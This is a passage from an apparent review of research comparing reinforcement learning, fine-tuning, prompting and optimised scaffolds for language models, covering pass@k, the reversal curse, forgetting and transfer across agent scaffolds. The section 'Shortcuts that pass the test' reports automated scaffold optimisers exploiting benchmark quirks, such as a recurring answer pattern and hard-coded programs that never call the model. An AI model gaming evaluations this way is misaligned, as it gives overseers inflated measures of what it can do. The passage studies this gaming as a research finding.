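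Kim and colleagues took their method from a debate about RL. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

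Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model choose good lines of reasoning more often but doesn't create new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. During their own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

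Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model across the range of k. Distillation brings in outside information, as a search does in a scaffold, but stores it in the weights.

#### Losses that hide gains

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. RL often uses eight rollouts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and a model with that rate is practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model produces, and the model can lose the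 ability to solve other problems.

Their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable.

The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout fails, but this training penalised each wrong answer, which made other answers more likely. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise attributes falling pass@k mainly to forgetting, and reports steady gains on previously unsolvable problems when a model trains only on hard ones.

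A practical version of this idea, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, produced modest gains. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks it stayed within half a point of the base model. It mostly prevented the loss of coverage that ordinary RL caused, but it lowered pass@1 somewhat.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

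A second reply is that base models do well at large k partly by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva and differed little from the base model on easier benchmarks.

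They also show why a reward for answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. These reach the right answer with probability α, and the other attempts do so with probability β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage that GRPO gives a sound attempt in a large group is approximately

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

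When sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, training makes it more common. But this argument assumes the model already makes some sound attempts for training to reinforce, so it explains more frequent success better than success on problems where the model had never reasoned correctly.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions it could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions in a set of school mathematics problems and for five of six clear cases on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge reasoning, and such a model can also make mistakes, even with repeated checks. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where luck is a less plausible explanation because a program is very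 unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

#### Tasks just beyond reach

The choice of training tasks may explain much of the disagreement. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. They started with arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, then applied RL using problems from one of several ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution only if both its steps and its answer were correct.

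RL never improved pass@128 on problems of the original length. But when RL trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones that the base model almost never solved. The models had learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains.

RL also needed relevant examples in the initial training data. It could transfer skills to a new kind of story when about 1% of that data was of that kind, but not when the share was 0.1% or less. These models had only 100 million weights, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger ones.

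The length of training may also matter. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that RL enabled a model to solve programming problems it previously could not, but only after a sudden improvement that could take hundreds or thousands of training steps to appear.

#### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might discover more if models could interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that could search for information. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions, then gave each system 64 attempts per test question.

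On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the original agent solved 77 at least once, the RL-trained agent 81 and the supervised one 73. The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed to solve one that the original did. It was slightly less accurate than the original on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but did better when both had about four or more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

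However, the evidence that RL expanded the range of problems the agent could solve is weak. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, where the search training had no overall effect, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the supervised agent did not, while the supervised agent solved only one that the RL-trained agent did not. Supervised training had cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, whereas RL preserved the variety. Fine-tuning on expert examples can therefore narrow the range of questions a model can solve as well as widen it, depending on what the examples add.

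#### What released models gained

Most of the experiments above train models under chosen conditions, but Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released RL-trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each had started from a model that already reasoned at length. Yang divided the gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. To allow for luck, the third part subtracts problems that the starting model solved but the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts.

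When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the gain came from finishing more answers. When it had enough tokens, the gain came from answering correctly more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of them still counted as newly solved after further sampling or reading.

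RL can thus give a model new abilities when the training tasks are just beyond what it can already do, but the usual recipes have mostly made existing abilities more reliable. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't show what much longer training does to the largest models.

### Does the model set a ceiling?

A scaffolded system can, in principle, exceed the potential of the frozen model it uses, because a scaffold can contain any program. For example, the scaffold could include a chess engine and pass every chess position to it, and the system would then play far better than the model alone. In the extreme case, the scaffold could contain a complete AI system of a different kind and ignore the language model.

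The argument shows that suitable code could exist, but not that anyone could write it or that an optimiser would find it. In the chess example, the engine's programmers solved the hard part. Where people have already built a calculator, a search engine or a database, connecting it to a model is an easy way to extend what the system can do. For a task such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a large program, there may be no such component. The system then has to rely on the model's judgement, which limits what the scaffold can achieve in practice.

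In one of Kim and colleagues' searches for scaffolds, none of the 40 candidates brought the 8B model up to the level of the 32B model on hard HotpotQA questions, at any number of attempts. Raising the limits per question from four model calls and two searches to 12 of each did not increase average coverage either. Better optimisers might find better scaffolds, but the possibility of an ideal scaffold is no basis for estimating how much better.

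Arguments about what RL can do in principle have the same weakness. RL can reinforce only outputs that the model has some chance of producing, but this excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. As Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. For both methods, the practical limit is how many attempts, training steps or scaffold revisions it takes to find the first success.

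## How well does each generalise to new cases?

A model that reads a fact in its prompt can usually draw more conclusions from it than a model trained on the same fact. Fine-tuning can do as well or better on new examples of a task, but it may damage abilities unrelated to that task. Optimised scaffolds don't change the model's own abilities, but many help much less on tasks outside the set used to develop them.

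### Early comparisons used unequal models

By 2023 several studies had reported that fine-tuned models generalised worse than prompted ones. Most compared a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3, with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues repeated the comparison with OPT, a family of open models, using the same model sizes and the same 16 examples for both methods.

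The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", and a model that only looks for shared words will get this wrong. With models of 6.7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher than prompting on these pairs. At 30 billion, the two methods scored within two points of each other. But a prompted model with 30 billion weights beat a fine-tuned one with 125 million by 7 to 11 points, so a difference in model size alone could produce the earlier finding.

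OPT was a weak model to prompt. Its context window of 2,048 tokens could not hold 32 examples from one of the datasets, and results for both methods varied widely between runs. The study removes one argument against fine-tuning, but because of these limits it doesn't show how the two methods would compare on a current model.

How well a fine-tuned model generalises also depends on the type of output. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a single task. On unfamiliar datasets for the same task, the fine-tuned models matched or beat the original at classification but did worse at writing summaries and questions. A classifier chooses from the same few labels wherever its input comes from, whereas a good summary of a scientific review looks quite different from one of a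 news story. Models trained to classify also mostly failed when asked to write text.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Fine-tuned models can fail to generalise from a fact to its reverse. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", although it can when the statement is in its prompt. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied such failures using invented facts, which the model could not have seen in its original training. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on each set of facts, and separately put the same facts in the prompt of a copy that had not been fine-tuned on them. Without either the fine-tuning or the facts in its prompt, the model scored near chance.

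The largest difference between prompting and fine-tuning came from a test using 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, which Berglund and colleagues had written for an earlier study. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. For example, "Daphne Barrington" preceded the title of the film she had directed. The test supplied the description and compared the probabilities the model gave to four names. With the facts in the prompt, accuracy was almost perfect. After fine-tuning, it was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also included a second group whose names sometimes followed their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always gave higher probabilities to names that had appeared in that position.

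The gap was smaller elsewhere:

- **Simple reversals.** The data held 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting won by less, perhaps because nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model's accuracy fell considerably.
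- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning beat chance, possibly because some valid conclusions resemble word patterns in the training data. Prompting did much better.
- **A connected body of knowledge.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Prompting had a moderate advantage overall. Fine-tuning managed some reversals here, probably because related facts offered another route to the answer. If the articles gave only one fact about a category, prompting improved very little on fine-tuning.

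In a smaller Gemini model with 8 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning did better than prompting on syllogisms about the connected categories. When the task was to learn an invented mathematical procedure, prompting did better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

The experiments gave fine-tuning and prompting nearly the same data. For the largest datasets, however, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference. This probably disadvantaged prompting, although many of the documents repeated the same facts. The researchers tested only one family of models and did not test newer models that reason at length before answering.

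#### Adding the missing inferences

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve how fine-tuning generalises. Before fine-tuning, they had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence in the training data. They also gave it the whole training set and asked, for each document in turn, what followed from that document in light of the others. They added the model's output to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data nearly matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests.

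The remedy works by putting the missing forms into the training data. The instructions for expanding each sentence included examples of reversals, and the test also used reversals. The result shows that a model can learn a reversed fact from a reversed sentence, but not that fine-tuning taught it to reverse facts in general. A firm that trains its expense agent on "Meals above £50 need approval" should likewise include questions about the opposite case, such as which meals need no approval.

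#### Why the two differ

Supervised fine-tuning on "B's mother is A" makes "A" more likely after "B's mother is", but it doesn't directly make "B" more likely after "A's son is". The second probability may still rise because both depend on the same weights, though the training objective doesn't require this.

When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both names and the relationship between them to compute its answer. It has already learned from a vast range of text how to restate a relationship in reverse, and it can apply that skill to names it has never seen. This explanation fits the results, although Lampinen and colleagues measured only the model's answers, not the computation that produced them.

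### The limits of context

The scaffold has to put the facts in the prompt on every call. If a search misses the right document, as in the *Blow Out* example, the model can't reason about its contents. The facts also have to fit in the context window, and irrelevant text can make the useful text less effective.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measured this dilution in a network that predicts which points in space lie inside an object. They scored predictions in bits, where a lower score means the network gave the true answer a higher probability. With 300 measured points on a chair as context, the network scored 4.99 bits at one small feature. Adding a patch of points that covered the feature cut the score to 0.05, while adding eight patches that missed it instead raised the score to 9.06. Adding the useful patch to those eight lowered the score to 0.02, so irrelevant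 context did harm only while the relevant evidence was missing. The network is not a language model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a long text prompt.

#### When each method must win

Chlon and Huang also work out conditions under which one method is certain to beat the other. They define the gain from a set of data as the number of bits it saves when the model predicts the answer to a new query. For either method, the average gain is

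$$G = I(Q;Z) + K - L$$

Here Z is the memory, either a processed prompt or fine-tuned weights, that the method builds from the data. I(Q;Z) is how much information Z contains about the query Q. K is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what format the answers take. L is what the model loses by using Z poorly.

Each method therefore has a ceiling:

$$G_{\text{prompt}} \le I(Q;D_w) + K, \qquad G_{\text{tuned}} \le \min\{I(Q;D),\,C\} + K$$

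D is the full data, D_w is the part that fits in the context window, and C is the most that fine-tuning can store about the data. Three rules follow:

- Fine-tuning must win if its measured gain is above the prompt's ceiling. This can happen only when the data overflow the window.
- The prompt must win if its measured gain is above the ceiling for fine-tuning. This can happen when training updates so few numbers that they can't store what the prompt contains.
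- If all the data fit in the window, fine-tuning can still win, but by no more than the prompted model's L.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, illustrates the last rule. It predicted new passages of Shakespeare better after fine-tuning on four passages than with the same four in its prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. All four fitted in its context window, so it was evidently making poor use of its prompt.

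The ceilings assume that the examples and the query come independently from one task, so they cover new examples of a familiar kind but not questions in a new form, such as reversals. Applying the first two rules also requires knowing how much information the data contain about the query, which is possible for artificial data but rarely for a firm's documents. For other cases, the paper provides a statistical test that compares the two methods on held-out queries.

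The researchers tested the rules on artificial number-prediction tasks, using a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 104,000 weights. When the examples fitted in the context window, putting them in the prompt beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made predictions worse. When the window held only eight examples, fine-tuning did better once 128 were available, and when it held 16, fine-tuning did better once 256 were available. The rules gave a verdict in advance for 25 of the 64 comparisons, and all 25 were correct.

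### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning on one task changes weights that other tasks also use, so a model can lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. As the new skill improved, older abilities stayed almost unchanged with RL but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

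This is probably because RL trains on text the model already produces. Suppose a model is shown an image of an even digit, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It currently answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% and "3" 10%. Reinforcing the correct answers moves it towards "4" at 67% and "8" at 33%, which is a small change. A supervised dataset might label every even image "0", which is also correct but which the model almost never answered before.

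Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting in which each attempt either succeeds or fails. RL then converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the original model and P* is the set of models within reach of training that always succeed. Among all of these, RL finds the one whose outputs have moved least from the original's.

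In their experiments, KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition task like the one above, and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, the researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from what the model trains on, and supervised fine-tuning can have it too.

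#### What later studies found

Other work supports the basic comparison. *GFT* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered scores on general reasoning tests, while GRPO largely preserved them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL kept more of a model's internal circuits intact but learned the new task more slowly.

The explanation is less certain. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, separately varying which model wrote the training text and the size of each weight update. With small updates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. With updates five times larger, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. With one of the two training objectives, accuracy on the new task was about the same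 at either update size. Training on its own text did help the small model with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because Piskorz and colleagues compared two forms of imitation, not RL with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many training settings, so a badly chosen update size probably doesn't explain the whole gap they found. But the newer study shows that gentle training can prevent much of the damage, even when the training text comes from another model.

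KL divergence on the new task also looks less reliable as a warning sign of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that it tracked forgetting on one dataset, but on another, higher divergence often went with less forgetting. Each comparison used only six trained models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting that depends on how far the model has drifted on the old task's prompts. GRPO's usual penalty measures drift only on the new task's prompts, so it may miss drift on others.

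One practical way to reduce the damage is to mix examples of older tasks into the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can preserve the old behaviour in a theoretical model of supervised fine-tuning. Another way is self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt acts as teacher and corrects answers that the model wrote without the demonstration. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes this method in its survey of recent work.

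### Do optimised scaffolds work on other tasks?

A scaffold can't cause this kind of forgetting, but an automated search can overfit a scaffold to the tasks used in the search, just as training can overfit a model's weights.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, measured how well optimised scaffolds generalise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. They optimised scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on 50 of the tasks and tested them on the other 450. Scaffolds from AHE, an earlier optimiser, gained 9 points on the 50 tasks used for optimisation and 3.1 on the rest. Those from their own method, HarnessCompass, gained 12 points on the 50 and 8.8 on the rest.

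| Scaffold | 50 practice tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal starting scaffold | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, general edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, plus the agent's own feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

HarnessCompass rejects any scaffold edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair, and requires each edit to state a general principle and when it applies. This rule alone produced most of the gain on unseen tasks. When the researchers also asked the agent what it had found difficult about the scaffold, scores rose by four points on practice tasks but fell by 2.6 on unseen ones. The full method develops code changes and instruction changes separately, then merges the useful ones. This recovered the loss.

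HarnessCompass's own developers made the comparison. The unseen tasks come from the same 12 software projects as the practice tasks, and nearly half of the 500 tasks are from one project, Django. The results therefore show that a scaffold can help with new faults in familiar projects, which is an easier test than new projects or other kinds of work would be.

#### Shortcuts that pass the test

Testing on unseen tasks from the same benchmark can miss overfitting when those tasks share the benchmark's quirks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser, 21 of which showed a clear gain on the practice tasks. An AI agent, with human review, looked for shortcuts in each optimised scaffold and removed them to see how far the score fell. The researchers also gave the original scaffold as much computation as the optimised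 one. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%.

The LiveMath benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three optimisers found the pattern. With one of the resulting scaffolds, a very small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

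A more extreme case came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. For each of the two smallest models, the optimiser wrote a program that never called the model. One of these programs had 503 lines, including a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. Scaffolds optimised on ALFWorld were also nearly perfect on unseen tasks, including types missing from the practice set. Ding and colleagues still count most of this gain as overfitting, because the programs rely on the benchmark's fixed wording and could fail after small changes. Such a program would be a good solution for someone whose tasks always follow that wording.

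On the other three benchmarks, gains were smaller on unseen tasks than on practice tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and in four the optimised scaffold did worse than the original. The usual safeguard is to choose the final scaffold by its score on a separate validation set. Across 16 settings, including ALFWorld, this raised the score on unseen tasks in ten and lowered it in six.

#### A text classifier on new datasets

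Kim and colleagues set a harder test by moving the text-classification scaffold that had done well on LawBench to three different datasets. They used it to label financial figures, emotions and banking queries, with labelled examples from each dataset. At a single attempt, it had a small advantage over the original scaffold on two of the three datasets, but that advantage was gone at two attempts. At 64 attempts, it trailed by 6, 8 and 11.33 points on the three datasets.

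The scaffold's errors on banking queries probably came from a rule in its code. When a dataset had at least 30 labels with short names, the scaffold chose a prompt that allowed several labels per answer. This suited LawBench's combined charges, but each banking query has only one correct label. For a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States, the system returned both "order_physical_card" and "country_support", when only the second was correct.

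## What happens when the model or the scaffold is replaced?

A fine-tuned model usually keeps some of its advantage in a new scaffold, but can lose all of it if the tool formats don't match. A scaffold developed for one model often helps another too, though the benefit varies and can shrink as the model improves.

Both kinds of replacement are common. DeepSeek introduced its V4 models in April 2026 and was serving V4.1-Flash by September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the new model solved 74.2% of DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. A firm that keeps an old model because it has fine-tuned it may therefore lose more than it gained from the fine-tuning. Scaffolds change too. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) points out that people choose programming agents for reasons such as price, licensing and privacy, rather than to match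 the scaffold an open model was trained in.

### Fine-tuned models in unfamiliar scaffolds

DCAS is a program that sits between a scaffold and a model and translates their messages, so researchers can swap the model without modifying the scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues compared four fine-tuned models with the models they started from, using the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. The four scaffolds were OpenHands, which most open projects use to collect training records; Claude Code; OpenCode, an open-source terminal agent; and the minimal mini-swe-agent. The SWE-Lego and Nebius models were trained on OpenHands records, SERA on records from another source, and Nex-N1 on records in many formats.

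The table shows the percentage of faults each model repaired. The figures in brackets are the change, in percentage points, from the original model in the same scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
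| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 44.2% in Claude Code, and Nebius fell from 49.7% to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these differences between scaffolds, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But the original models had lower scores to begin with, and Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score than SWE-Lego did when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent (72% compared with 29%).

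The gains in brackets are more useful than the drops for deciding whether to fine-tune. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned model beat the original in 11 of 12 cases. For SWE-Lego and Nebius, fine-tuning added about 24 points in OpenHands and an average of about 12 in the other three scaffolds. The true loss from leaving OpenHands may be smaller, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, which may have used more favourable settings.

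Fine-tuning did harm in only one case, where OpenCode could not parse the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls. As a result, most of the model's runs there contained no action that the scaffold could carry out. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because their training context length conflicted with a fixed limit in the scaffold. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the models' context length, and the table shows the scores after the fix. A short trial run would reveal either problem, and code that translates between formats might fix the first.

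Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Thangarajah and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, another programming model, that models trained in OpenHands did poorly in a scaffold called SWE-agent, while transfer from SWE-agent to OpenHands was moderately successful.

A new scaffold can also raise a fine-tuned model's score. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for office tasks such as e-mail and scheduling, using about 200 synthetic tasks. When they moved the model to ZeroClaw, a stronger scaffold, the share of a benchmark's tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%, and the share it solved on all three attempts rose from 31.7% to 41.0%. Measuring how much of the training carried over would require the original model's scores in both scaffolds.

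### What training teaches besides the task

Along with the task, the model learns the tool names, argument order and punctuation of the calls in its training records. It also learns to produce calls in this form after prompts with a particular layout.

Suppose the firm fine-tunes its expense agent in a scaffold that has a tool called "submit_claim" and always puts the receipt at the end of the prompt. The firm then moves the model to a scaffold that calls the tool "create_expense" and puts the receipt before a summary of earlier steps. The model may still recognise that a £60 dinner needs approval, but call a tool that no longer exists or misread the receipt.

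The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, describes three forms of this overfitting, based on its work on a programming model for the Chinese company Kuaishou:

- **Format.** The model becomes tied to one way of writing actions, and more of its tool calls fail to parse when the format changes.
- **Context structure.** The model depends on the order in which the training scaffold arranged past messages, and does worse when another scaffold rearranges them.
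- **Control flow.** The model relies on the scaffold to prompt it to reflect or stop, and fails to plan for itself when those prompts are missing.

SWE-Lego's failure in OpenCode is a clear example of format overfitting. The other two are harder to detect because the agent keeps running but makes worse decisions.

#### Is planning the main cause?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that differences in planning account for much of the drop. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning stage, OpenHands spreads planning across its steps, and mini-swe-agent has no planning stage. A model trained in one of these scaffolds may therefore have learned habits that don't suit the others.

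To test how much planning matters, they gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model running in Claude Code, plans from different sources. It repaired 42.8% of the faults without a plan, 48.2% with its own plans and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. Good plans clearly help, but this doesn't show that unfamiliar planning habits caused the earlier drops. The planning model had up to 500 turns to explore the code before Qwen3-Coder began repairs, so Sonnet's plans could include much of the diagnosis.

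The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder on 576 successful Claude Code records, each containing a plan and the work that followed. Without a plan at test time, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, the last equal to eight faults out of 500. When the model wrote its own plan first, both before and after training, the gains were 7.6, 5.2 and 2.0 points. Some of what it learned carried over to the other scaffolds, but the gain was largest in the one that had produced the records.

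A second version of the model was trained only on the planning stage of those records. It scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan, slightly above the 52.8% scored by the model trained on both stages. The researchers take this as evidence that it had learned Claude Code's general way of organising work. It may also have learned to search code better, because the planning stage involves a lot of searching. The researchers acknowledge that scaffolds differ in tool formats and context handling as well as planning, and that their experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

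### Does training in several scaffolds help?

If a model overfits to one scaffold's conventions, varying those conventions during training should help. The KwaiKAT Team randomly rewrites tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates while keeping the tools' functions the same. It also runs RL in several complete scaffolds, including mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The team expects the model to generalise across scaffolds, but it ran its main evaluation in Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so those scores don't test that expectation.

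DeepSeek-AI tested its model in eight configurations of six scaffolds, keeping the weights and tasks the same. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. These scores varied much less than in the DCAS comparison, where the scores of each of the four models varied by at least 27 points.

DeepSeek-AI trained the model with RL in the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and its own DeepSeek Harness. The company doesn't mention Codex or mini-swe-agent in its description of that training. The model's scores were at or near the bottom of both ranges in Codex and at or near the top in mini-swe-agent. Its scores in OpenCode were also near the bottom, although OpenCode was part of the training. Familiarity with a scaffold therefore doesn't explain the differences, and some scaffolds may suit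 these tasks better. The company did not compare the model with a version trained in one scaffold, so its stability could come from varied training, from its much larger size (552 billion weights) or from both.

#### Evidence that mixing is not enough

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from Nex-N1 that training on a mix of formats is not enough for a model to work well across scaffolds. Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two thirds in mini-swe-agent. This evidence comes from one model, and there was no otherwise identical model trained on a single format to compare it with. Nex-N1's training data may also have contained little that resembled OpenCode or mini-swe-agent.

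Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Harness-S*, using models with 4 and 9 billion weights. They first developed 19 variants of one scaffold, each aimed at particular kinds of failure. During GRPO training, the model attempts each task eight times in the original scaffold. If all eight attempts fail, they provide no training signal, so a panel of language models chooses eight of the variants and the model makes one attempt in each. These new attempts replace the failed ones in training.

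The researchers compared this with a fixed mixture, in which four of every eight attempts ran in Claude Code regardless of the task's difficulty. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in three attempts, always in the original scaffold. SWE-Gym consists of software repair tasks and DBBench of database tasks.

| Training of the 4B model | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
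|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.62% | 19.38% | 59.00% |
| GRPO in the original scaffold | 60.31% | 24.38% | 66.67% |
| GRPO, with extra attempts after failures | 61.83% | 25.63% | 67.33% |
| GRPO, half the attempts in Claude Code | 57.63% | 25.63% | 65.67% |
| Harness-S | 67.56% | 38.75% | 73.33% |

Fixed mixing slightly reduced scores on two of the three benchmarks. Extra attempts in the original scaffold helped only a little, so more attempts alone do not explain Harness-S's better results. On AppWorld, Harness-S gave the model more to learn from because 79% of its training groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 65% for standard GRPO.

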